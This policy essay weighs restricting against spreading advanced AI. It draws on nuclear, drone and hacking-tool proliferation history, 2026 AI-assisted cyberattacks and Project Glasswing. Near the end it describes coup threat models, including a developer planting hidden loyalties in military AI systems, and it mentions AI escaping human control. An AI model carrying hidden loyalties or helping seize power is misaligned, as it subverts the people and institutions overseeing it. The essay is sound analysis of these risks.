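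The same reasoning applies to halving the number of people with access to the technology, which weakens the case for modest limits on AI exports. Limits that keep a technology within a small, known group are more valuable. Bostrom notes that a dangerous technology may at first need special equipment and training, so screening the staff of a few laboratories would reduce the risk for several years. Spreading models or equipment quickly would shorten that period.

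For longer-lasting protection, Bostrom sees only two general solutions: policing good enough to stop almost any individual, and global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a necklace of cameras and microphones that every citizen would have to wear while AI watches for suspicious behavior. He acknowledges that he says almost nothing about the disadvantages, which are serious. Such a system would give a government the means for totalitarian rule, and heavy surveillance could radicalize otherwise harmless people.

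Others doubt that the world is moving toward the situation he describes. *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, says nobody has produced a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage through guns, germs, hacking or other means. It adds that extreme and unlikely cases are a bad basis for policy.

Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the vulnerable world hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. Hanson's demand for data is fair but hard to satisfy, because a technology that suddenly made mass destruction easy would produce no trend beforehand. AI could still provide some evidence, since cheaper and better models should first lead to more attacks by people with little skill.

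### More attacks with cheap models

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks, according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using software, originally built for security testers, that lets AI agents carry out an attack. They paired it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorized access to closed models.

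The report came soon after a more cautious one. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne had warned at the start of November of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, but that officials had not yet seen more exploitation of software flaws. Part of the increase may have begun before anyone could measure it.

The NCSC attributed the increase to lower costs and greater speed, scale and persistence. It said that the weaknesses attackers exploited were not new and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. In the formula's terms, the number of attacks was growing while the harm from each stayed about the same.

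The American evidence is similar but vaguer. On December 5 the FBI warned that since at least October attackers had used AI against organizations in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide, including governments and police. The bureau did not identify the attackers or the American agencies they targeted (Skinner 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). CISA, the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

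Both the British and the American warnings concern Artex, an open-source tool for testing security. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) reports that criminals began abusing it within weeks of its release in July. The code-sharing site GitHub removed it on October 8, but a scan of the internet up to late November found 8,427 exposed Artex control panels, 90 percent of which first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so this is not a count of attackers, but it does show that a takedown achieves little once people have copies. People still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, so the number of people willing to attack remains a limit.

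Some evidence suggests that AI could make individual attacks worse as well as more common. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that Z.ai's open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each, and the attacks needed only one click from the victim. Such attacks normally take specialist skill, but at that price thousands of groups could afford them.

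An American advisory in August found that AI-written scripts had greatly reduced the skill and time needed to attack industrial equipment, according to TechRadar. The advisory came a month after an attack on 30 community water systems in Minnesota that showed signs of Iranian involvement. Unlike most fraud, an attack on water or power can endanger lives. But the suspected attacker in Minnesota was a state that already had hackers, so the incident is weak evidence that AI has given new groups the ability to do this kind of harm.

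### What a year without a catastrophe proves

Thousands of firms and groups could adapt strong open models in 2026, and nobody has reported an AI-assisted attack that killed a million people or cost $100 billion. If 5,000 such actors each had a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that year, the formula gives a less than 1 percent chance of a year without one. The average chance per actor was therefore probably lower than 0.1 percent, at least with the models available during most of the year.

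But the average risk per actor could still be high enough to matter. If each of 5,000 actors had a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, one would occur in 39 percent of years, so a year without one would be unsurprising. The past year is also weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which attackers have had for only a few months, and no evidence about models that do not yet exist.

For smaller harms, the expected number of incidents matters more than the chance of at least one. That chance cannot exceed 100 percent, but the expected number, n × p, keeps growing with the number of attackers. If 500 criminals each carry out two successful attacks a year, there are 1,000 incidents. With 5,000 criminals there are 10,000, even if no attack is worse than before. Puri cites an FBI figure of $2.9 billion lost in 2023 to scams that impersonate business contacts by email. Such losses would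 have to grow about 34-fold to pass Saeri's threshold of $100 billion. AI could cause a financial catastrophe through very many ordinary crimes, but the evidence from 2026 falls far short of that.

### Biological weapons

A single successful biological attack could kill far more people than a typical cyberattack, so even a small increase in the number of actors capable of one matters. So far there is little sign that AI has given complete beginners that capability. In a randomized laboratory trial with 153 participants, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant advantage (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

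The result supports the view that practical skill remains a barrier, but it does not prove that the models were useless. If half the novices had AI help that made no difference, and only 5 percent of people could finish the tasks unaided, about four in each group would be expected to succeed. Help that doubled this number to eight would be hard to tell apart from luck, but it would matter a great deal if millions of people had it.

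The trial also tested only beginners. Trained biologists already have many of the practical skills and might gain more from advice on a particular problem. The models it tested are now more than a year old. Given how far open models usually lag, they probably already offer help at that level without any supervision, and stronger help will follow.

AI companies have been less confident than the trial might suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that several released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Users can often remove such safeguards from open models.

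Biological threats are also harder to monitor than cyber threats. Small cyberattacks are frequent enough that agencies such as the NCSC can detect a rise within months. Biological attacks are so rare that the number of people able to carry one out could grow for years without a visible change in the number of attacks.

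## What does the history of weapons proliferation show about supplying civilian technology?

Countries that sold civilian nuclear technology after 1953 helped a few of their customers build bombs, but most customers never tried. Help with the technology for making bomb material contributed most to the spread of weapons. Ordinary power stations had little measurable effect, partly because they made buyers dependent on their suppliers. Armed drones spread faster than nuclear weapons because more sellers offered them, and hacking tools did so because a single theft was enough. AI chips are similar to nuclear equipment in many ways, while model weights are more like stolen hacking tools.

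### Atoms for Peace and India's bomb

The hardest part of making a nuclear bomb is producing the plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Enrichment plants raise the share of uranium atoms that split easily. Most power stations need only slightly enriched uranium, but the plants that make it can keep enriching it until it is fit for a bomb. Reactors create plutonium as they run, and a reprocessing plant can extract it from their used fuel. A government can justify either an enrichment plant or a reprocessing plant as part of an energy program.

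President Dwight Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear technology for peaceful uses in a speech to the United Nations on December 8, 1953. Under the resulting Atoms for Peace program, the United States supplied research reactors, information and training to countries around the world. Other countries also became suppliers. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, studied more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found that suppliers mainly wanted to strengthen their allies and alliances, and that worries about proliferation explained very little of their behavior.

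India used civilian nuclear technology from other countries to develop a nuclear explosive. In 1956 Canada agreed to supply it with a research reactor, and the United States provided heavy water to run it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors checked. Indian engineers then built their own reprocessing plant and extracted plutonium from the reactor's fuel. On May 18, 1974, India used that plutonium in a test that it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

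Suppliers then tightened their terms. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on conditions for sales. In 1978 the United States began to require buyers to accept inspections of all their nuclear facilities, including those it had not supplied. As Miller (2017) recounts in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule in 1992, almost four decades after Eisenhower's speech.

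### Why Kennedy's forecast did not come true

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons left on their territory.

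Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, the treaty guaranteed them access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five countries that had already tested weapons promised to work toward disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. The inspections mainly verify what a state has declared, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation warns that states may still be able to conceal other activity.

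The treaty was one of several causes. American protection gave allies such as Japan and West Germany less need for a bomb, and many governments could not have afforded one. Some people also thought Kennedy's fear was misplaced, including the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, who argued that more nuclear-armed states might make war less likely.

The low number is therefore weak evidence that civilian supply was harmless. Governments expected it to be dangerous and spent decades reducing the danger, which is why Miller calls the fear of reactors at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy". He counts 17 countries that seriously pursued nuclear weapons after 1954, seven of which succeeded.

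### How Pakistan became a supplier

In the early 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch company that served a European uranium enrichment project. He copied designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that enrich uranium, and took them to Pakistan, where he ran the country's main enrichment laboratory. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) reports that China also gave Pakistan enrichment technology, highly enriched uranium and a weapon design between 1981 and 1986, and that Chinese technicians stayed until the enrichment plant was fully operational.

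From 1987 to 2002, Khan and his partners passed enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. They bought some parts from European dealers, had others made in a Malaysian factory and shipped goods through Dubai. Libya also received a weapon design. In October 2003, officials found centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya, which gave up its program two months later. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004.

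Khan presented himself as acting alone. According to a Wilson Center summary, Kroenig argues instead that the Pakistani government accepted and supported the transfers to complicate American strategy. If he is right, the network was partly a private smuggling business and partly a tool of state policy.

Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* traces the chain of nuclear assistance further back. The Soviet Union helped China from 1958 to 1960, China helped Pakistan in the 1980s, and Pakistan then helped three more countries. The Soviet Union wanted a stronger ally against the United States and had no say in what Pakistan did 30 years later. A supplier that judges only its direct customer can miss most of the risk.

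### What the statistics show

Researchers disagree about whether such cases are typical. Much of their disagreement comes from counting different kinds of help.

| Study | What counts as help | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Civilian cooperation agreements of any kind | Over 2,000 agreements, 1950–2000 | Recipients are more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed |
| Kroenig | Help with bomb material or weapon design | 156 countries, 1945–2000 | Risk of acquiring weapons is about 8 times as high |
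| Miller | A power reactor, working or under construction | About 6,200 country-years, 1954–2000 | No significant effect on starting a program |

Fuhrmann (2009, *Spreading Temptation*) found that civilian nuclear help raised the chances of a weapons program most when the recipient also faced a security threat. The effect extended to seemingly harmless help, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors, and he concluded that no nuclear assistance is proliferation-proof. India's test fits this well, since its plutonium came from a research reactor.

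Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, responded to Fuhrmann in the same journal. His result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, an agreement may never lead to a transfer of technology. Miller points out that more than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Second, a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to seek civilian help, so some agreements may result from nuclear ambition instead of causing it.

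Kroenig studied only "sensitive assistance," which he defines as another state's help in designing or building a weapon, a significant quantity of bomb-grade material from another state, or another state's help in building an enrichment or reprocessing plant. Ordinary power and research reactors don't count. Twelve countries received sensitive assistance between 1958 and 1997. Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how much each factor multiplies the chance that a country without the bomb acquires it in a given year. In the model, sensitive assistance raised that chance by 711 percent (a coefficient of 2.093, or a factor of about 8.1).

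Among the 18 countries that already had weapons programs, sensitive assistance still made success about 4.4 times as likely. This partly answers the objection that ambition explains the recipients' success, because all 18 had shown that they wanted a bomb. But the evidence is limited. Only three of the twelve recipients, China, Israel and Pakistan, had nuclear weapons by 2000, and North Korea followed in 2006. The standard error on Kroenig's main estimate implies the true multiplier could be anywhere from about 2 to 28. A country's own industry mattered more than foreign help. Countries above a threshold of steel and electricity production were about 31 times as likely to acquire weapons as those below it.

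Miller asked a narrower question than Fuhrmann, whether countries with nuclear power programs are more likely to seek weapons. In a given year, a country with a power reactor working or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. The difference rests on few cases, about four starts in one group and eleven in the other. When Miller counted only working reactors, countries that had them were less likely to start a program, at 0.17 percent against 0.25 percent.

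Countries with reactors are also richer and more industrial, which could explain any difference. After controlling for this, Miller estimated that having a power program multiplied the odds of starting a weapons program by 1.4, compared with 7.2 for industrial capacity in the same model. The effect of power programs was not statistically significant in any of his nine models. Among countries that pursued weapons, four of the nine with power programs succeeded, as did three of the eight without them.

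Miller admits that weapons programs are so rare that his tests could miss a real effect. His data cannot rule out a 40 percent increase, which would matter to a supplier that sold reactors to 30 countries. He also excluded research reactors because he wanted to study power programs. His result therefore doesn't contradict the evidence from India, whose bomb came from research reactor assistance.

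Together, the studies support a strong conclusion only about enrichment and reprocessing. Help with these processes, which can produce bomb material, probably raised the risk of proliferation a great deal, though nobody can say exactly how much. Power reactors had little measurable effect. Researchers still dispute the effect of research reactors and training, which seems to depend on whether the recipient already had a reason to want a bomb.

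### Why buyers of reactors held back

Miller suggests two reasons why nuclear power programs did not lead to more bombs. The programs made secret weapons work easier to detect, and they gave suppliers something to withhold.

A power program involves large buildings, foreign contractors and usually inspectors. Miller checked 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons program 15 percent of the time when the country had a power reactor working or under construction, and 52 percent of the time when it had neither. Countries with power programs faced American sanctions in 29 percent of the years in which they pursued weapons, compared with 9 percent for countries without such programs. The declassified assessments may not be typical of those still secret, but the differences are large.

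Some governments avoided this attention by pursuing weapons without a nuclear power program. North Korea had been building a plutonium reactor for two years when American intelligence first noticed it in 1982. In 1983 the CIA saw no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought an Iraqi bomb would depend on buying a foreign reactor. Iraq instead developed uranium enrichment largely in secret and was probably a few years from a crude weapon when the 1991 Gulf War ended its program.

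Dependence on foreign fuel restrained several other countries. Sweden began its nuclear energy program in the late 1940s partly to prepare for a bomb. By 1963 its officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched American uranium would be cheaper than their own design. The United States had kept the price low to encourage this choice, and the fuel came with inspections. In 1977 most of the Taiwanese officials who met to discuss American demands thought Taiwan had to accept them, because reactors would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons program in the same decade under similar pressure from the United States and Canada.

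All three were friendly to the United States, and Taiwan and South Korea also relied on it for their defense, so these are favorable cases for the argument. Pressure worked less well elsewhere. South African leaders believed sanctions would continue because of apartheid even if they stopped their weapons program. The United States sanctioned India and Pakistan in the late 1970s but later waived the penalties when it had other priorities. Both countries went on to build arsenals.

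### Armed drones and the effect of a second supplier

Armed drones had looser controls than nuclear technology. The Missile Technology Control Regime, a voluntary agreement from 1987, discourages exports of drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The United States followed it strictly for years and sold armed drones to very few allies, but China never joined.

*Who's Prone to Drone?*, by Michael Horowitz, Joshua Schwartz and Matthew Fuhrmann, examines which countries sought or obtained armed drones between 1994 and 2019. It finds that before 2011 a country's type of government made little difference to whether it did so. After China began exporting armed drones around that year, non-democracies became significantly more likely than democracies to seek and obtain them. By the paper's count, only three countries had armed drones before 2011, and 18 more obtained them by 2019.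 China supplied 11 countries in that period.

American refusals to sell armed drones helped create a market for Chinese ones. The United Arab Emirates and Jordan could not get armed American drones, so they bought from China. Buyers of Chinese drones also mostly avoided the conditions that the United States placed on the use of its own. In 2020 the United States relaxed its interpretation of the export rules to win back customers, but by then Turkey was also becoming a major exporter. This supports the adoption-first argument that refusing to sell can give a rival the market without keeping the technology scarce.

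The restrictions had some effect while few countries could make good armed drones. The United States first used one in combat in 2001, and the technology took about a decade to spread beyond three countries. Refusing to sell stops working once a rival has a product that buyers will accept and can make enough to meet demand, as Chinese drone makers could. Huawei can't yet make enough, but Chinese developers of open-weight models can supply any number of customers at almost no extra cost.

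Drones also reached armed groups. The Islamic State dropped small explosives from hobby drones in Iraq, and the Houthi movement in Yemen attacked Saudi targets with drones based on Iranian designs. Export rules for large military drones could do little to restrict hobby drones, which were sold in electronics shops.

### Hacking tools that escaped

Beginning in 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published some of the tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into computers, which the agency had never meant to export. On April 14, 2017, the group released EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had published a fix a month earlier.

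On May 12, 2017, hackers whom the United States and Britain later linked to North Korea released WannaCry, a program that used EternalBlue to spread by itself and locked files for ransom. It infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. In June, Russian military hackers used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. The White House estimated NotPetya's total damage at over $10 billion, about a tenth of the threshold for a catastrophe in the expert survey described in the previous section.

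Microsoft released a fix 59 days before the WannaCry attack, but many defenders had not installed it. The US National Security Agency had built the exploit used in WannaCry for itself, and North Korea, a much poorer state, had it within four weeks of its public release. The case is evidence against careless exports and also against relying too much on secrecy at home, because a government can restrict every sale and still have its most dangerous software stolen.

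Commercial spyware spread through ordinary sales. The Israeli company NSO Group sold Pegasus, which takes control of a phone and reads its messages, to governments for use against criminals and terrorists. Israel licensed the exports. Some customers used Pegasus against journalists, opposition politicians and human rights workers, and in 2021 the United States put NSO on a trade blacklist. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment counted at least 74 governments, more than half of them autocracies, that had bought spyware or tools for extracting data from devices between 2011 and 2023.

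Licensing did not prevent this misuse, partly because the buyers were the approved customers. Brokers and resellers have also reportedly helped the industry expand despite regional export controls and trade bans, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). American agencies describe the same problem with accounts that Chinese companies use to distill AI models.

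### Why analysts disagree about the nuclear comparison

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for tracking advanced AI chips much as governments track enriched uranium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2026 that selling such chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, rejects such comparisons because people everywhere use his company's chips for ordinary purposes. Amodei and Huang each have a commercial interest in their position, since export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Nvidia sales.

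Horowitz, of the drone study, and Lauren Kahn rejected the comparison in a 2025 article on AI governance. They see AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity, with so many uses that governments should regulate particular applications instead of restricting the whole field. Chatham House makes a related objection to treating chips as a chokepoint. It argues that limits on hardware worked in the Cold War because hardware almost entirely determined computing power, but AI developers can now improve their models with better algorithms and designs, as DeepSeek did.

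Kembery takes a middle position. He cites the physicist Emilio Segrè's remark that plans for the atomic bomb would have "come to naught" if a few physical quantities had differed by a factor of two. If bombs had been easier to make, the controls that limited their spread would have failed. Kembery thinks large AI training runs still resemble the nuclear case because they need expensive, visible data centers, but that smaller, hidden and open-weight models resemble a world in which the bomb was easy to make.

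His distinction seems right. The nuclear comparison is useful for the parts of AI that closely share the features that made nuclear controls work, and misleading for the others.

### Countable chips and copyable weights

Nuclear controls depend on scarce materials. Inspectors can compare the weight of uranium entering a plant with the weight leaving it. A country that gives its plutonium to another no longer has it, and each additional bomb requires more.

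Advanced chips are also scarce and countable, but governments have to track far more of them. The world has about 400 working power reactors and millions of AI chips. A shipment of 10,000 smuggled chips would be a tiny fraction of the total but could still be enough to train a useful model.

Anyone who has a model's weights can copy them without limit, so the history of EternalBlue is a better guide to what happens after a leak. But Microsoft's fix made EternalBlue useless against any computer that installed it, whereas attackers can use a capable AI model to look for new flaws after defenders have repaired the old ones.

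Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and ordinary help could still be useful for AI. The weights of a model with a dangerous capability would be the closest equivalent of bomb-grade material. Detailed training methods would resemble a weapon design, and experienced engineers would resemble the Chinese technicians who stayed in Pakistan. A service that answers a hospital's questions and runs on servers the developer controls would be closer to an imported power station. By this reading, an export package that includes experts who teach a national laboratory to train large models deserves more concern than one that provides only access to finished models.

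Civilian and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI chips than for nuclear technology. An enrichment plant is a separate and expensive facility, and a country with two reactors can hardly justify building one. In 2009 the UAE agreed to forgo enrichment and reprocessing in return for American nuclear cooperation, and inspectors know what a breach would look like. They would have no such sign with AI chips, because the same chips can run models for customers and train new ones.

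### Programs that show and programs that hide

Seismic stations around the world can detect a nuclear test, and India's test led directly to stricter export rules. An AI system can acquire a dangerous capability without any similar event that foreign governments could detect.

Some nuclear programs stayed hidden for years, which makes the nuclear record less reassuring. According to research that Miller cites, most countries that developed their own gas centrifuges did so undetected. The largest AI training runs are easier to find than centrifuge plants because they use so much electricity, but fine-tuning an open model leaves almost nothing to observe.

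Adoption-first advocates can infer from Miller's intelligence data that Washington will probably know more about a country's AI program if American companies build and run its data centers than if the country uses smuggled chips or Chinese equipment. But in the same data, American agencies overestimated weapons programs in 48 percent of their assessments of countries with power reactors, compared with 15 percent for countries without them. In the racing models described earlier, overestimating a rival can make the leader less careful.

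### States and everyone else

The nuclear studies cover only states. No terrorist group has built a nuclear weapon, mainly because bomb material is hard to make or steal. Sanctions, alliances and the threat of retaliation can influence a government, which has territory and trade to lose.

The spread of weapons among states is a fairly good comparison for training frontier models. For small groups that use or adapt existing models, hobby drones and leaked exploits are more relevant. Kennedy worried that 25 countries might have nuclear weapons. Far fewer do today, but that is no basis for predicting how many people will misuse software that thousands of groups can download.

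Even among states, nuclear history may understate the danger, because nuclear weapons are hard to use without starting a war. Governments have frequently used spyware and cyberattacks, often with few consequences for themselves. A state that would never fire a nuclear weapon might use an AI system to attack a rival's hospitals or power grid and deny responsibility.

### The supplier's later leverage

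The strongest historical support for adoption-first policy comes from Sweden, Taiwan and South Korea, where dependence on American supply gave the United States influence. Miller notes that only 12 countries make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, while 31 have working nuclear power programs. He has also proposed that the United States rebuild its position as a reactor exporter to regain some of its lost influence. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, and buyers need new ones every few years.

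Leverage works only if the supplier is willing to use it. In the 1970s the United States was ready to lose reactor and fuel sales to stop a weapons program, though it later excused India and Pakistan. A government that measures success by its share of the world market would find it harder to cut off a large customer, because each cutoff would give Huawei a chance to win the business. The July 2026 rule that lets Emirati government agencies import advanced chips without a license also removes a routine opportunity to ask questions.

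Withdrawing supply is also slow to take effect when the buyer has already learned a lot. The Soviet Union recalled its nuclear experts from China in 1960, and China tested its first bomb four years later. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights would not need those four years, because they already have the finished product.

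## Could a world with more capable actors be safer?

Having a larger number of capable actors could make the world safer against some harms. If software companies, hospitals and governments get strong AI early, they can fix their weaknesses before attackers have an equally good model. Competition among several developers can also make it harder for any one of them to seize power. These benefits depend on who gains access and when, and having more capable actors does little to protect against a biological attack by a small group or an AI system outside human control.

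### Time for defenders to prepare

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that AI may help terrorists kill thousands or millions of people, but she rejects the idea that governments should try to contain dangerous models indefinitely. A government can track the frontier by watching a few huge data centers. To stop everyone from reaching a fixed capability, such as help with engineering smallpox, it has to watch smaller and smaller computers as the cost of reaching that capability falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

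Toner would use the "adaptation buffer" to prepare defenses. This buffer is the time between the first frontier model with a dangerous capability and the point when similar models are widely available. It resembles the critical period that Pilz and colleagues describe, but many of Toner's defenses do not involve AI. They include teaching power and water companies about coming threats, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment. Governments can lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release or by predicting a capability before it arrives.

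This argument supports a modest delay more than rapid spread. Toner welcomes the months when the newest models stay closed, and thinks chip controls could realistically limit how many actors build frontier-size clusters. Speaking to 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, she criticized the reported sale of hundreds of thousands of chips to the UAE. Her argument covers deliberate misuse by people, not AI systems that escape control, and she warns that very fast progress could leave too little time to prepare even for misuse.

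### Resilience instead of restriction

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more supportive of wide use. They share the forecast that AI will change society gradually. In slides on their 2025 essay, both titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan summarizes their advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion." Resilience here means the ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source.

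Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that restricting access relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it and leave an unprepared society exposed. They think the gap between the frontier and public models is at most a few months. To extend it, governments would have to license new models, restrict open weights and perhaps limit the movement of researchers.

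Kapoor and Narayanan's best example is fuzzers, programs that test software by bombarding it with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download them. Defenders gained more from them than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later lifted most of those limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

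These examples are weak because society could withstand the early losses. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the first internet worms badly upset the balance and that 15-year-olds took down major websites. A similar period of learning with engineered viruses could kill millions of people. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that governments can strengthen the physical barriers to such an attack now.

Resilience also protects people only once it has been built, and Kapoor and Narayanan say the US government has invested too little in it, partly because it requires many agencies to cooperate. Their case therefore shows how wider access might become tolerable, and a government that promotes diffusion but neglects resilience carries out only half of their policy. A government can use both resilience and controls. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommend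 adaptation as a complement to controls that becomes more important as the number of developers grows.

### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

Project Glasswing is the largest public test of whether defenders can use a head start. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release, so that they could find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searched open-source programs for flaws itself. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

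The partners found many serious flaws and often fixed them quickly. In about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they found more than 10,000 that it classed as high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model. Companies using a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

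Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, has fared worse. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to a message on the security mailing list Openwall (2026). By November 2, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and counted 629 patches on its public dashboard. The number of reported but unpatched flaws roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to 4,458. At the average pace of those months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if no new reports arrived.

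Critics' figures make the record look even worse. VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, reports nearly 12,000 new findings since September and only 15 new fixes in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted fixes using the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's detailed ledger. Anthropic separately counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, and neither figure includes what partners quietly fix in their own products (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Anthropic's broader count was 421 in September (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*), so it rose by 208 over the same period.

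Even 208 patches is few compared with 12,000 findings, but most of the findings are unchecked candidates. Outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of 37,966 by November, and confirmed 94 percent of the ones they reviewed. Many also matter less than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws critical or high, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 percent. VulnCheck has seen attackers use only two of the 442 published flaws that it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may not have been very useful to attackers, or defenders may have dealt with them first.

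Checking findings before reporting them seems to help. Cornelißen's own, much smaller project verified each of its 120 findings before reporting it, and maintainers have fixed about 80 percent. Anthropic partly moved away from this practice in October, when it began offering open-source projects free scans. Some projects now receive unchecked reports at their own request. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic because they did not consider them security flaws.

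The head start was short. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted on June 2 that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. The open model GLM-5.3 took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building complete attacks. The table shows how many flaws are left if attackers get an equally good model after either five or twelve months, assuming defenders fix a constant share of the remaining flaws each month.

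| Time defenders take to fix half the flaws | Left after 5 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 18% | 2% |
| 6 months | 56% | 25% |
| 1 year | 75% | 50% |
| 3 years | 91% | 79% |

A longer delay is most valuable when defenders are making progress but have not finished. A company that repairs its own code within weeks can manage with a five-month buffer, while volunteers with a backlog of several years would gain little even from a full year.

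Users who haven't installed a patch remain at risk after its release, as WannaCry and the Firefox attacks built with GLM-5.3 showed. The Decoder's *Anthropic study shows AI needs hours, not weeks, to build exploits* describes experiments on Firefox and Windows in which models turned published patches into working attacks within hours. Users who are slow to update may now have less than a day before a working attack exists.

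Wider access to monitored models would help defenders who can act on what they find, and an export program could reach many of them abroad. Preparing for biological threats takes longer. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genome to approval, which was exceptionally fast, and factories needed many more months to supply the world. A buffer of a few months is too short to develop and produce a vaccine, though it may be long enough to extend the screening of DNA orders.

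### A few holders as a danger in themselves

A government that restricts AI to a few trusted organizations gives them a great deal of power. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups that advanced AI could remove a safeguard. People who seize power have always needed soldiers, police and officials, some of whom may refuse to obey, but AI systems that could do the same work might not refuse. A head of state could replace staff with systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army later adopts. A small group could also keep the best tools for hacking, planning or weapons design to itself.

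More capable actors would help against all three. Rival developers have the skill to inspect each other's systems and a motive to expose wrongdoing, and a group cannot have exclusive access to something its opponents also have. Davidson and his coauthors therefore recommend sharing strong capabilities with several independent groups and subjecting developers to rules and audits.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) applies similar reasoning to proposals to merge the leading Western developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most tasks. A single project would end racing between Western companies. It would also remove the competition that pushes them to sell good models widely, and tie the remaining developer more closely to the US government. The effect on the race with China is unclear. A merged project might gain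 a longer lead, giving it time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own developers or trying harder to steal the results. Forethought tentatively concludes that centralizing would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

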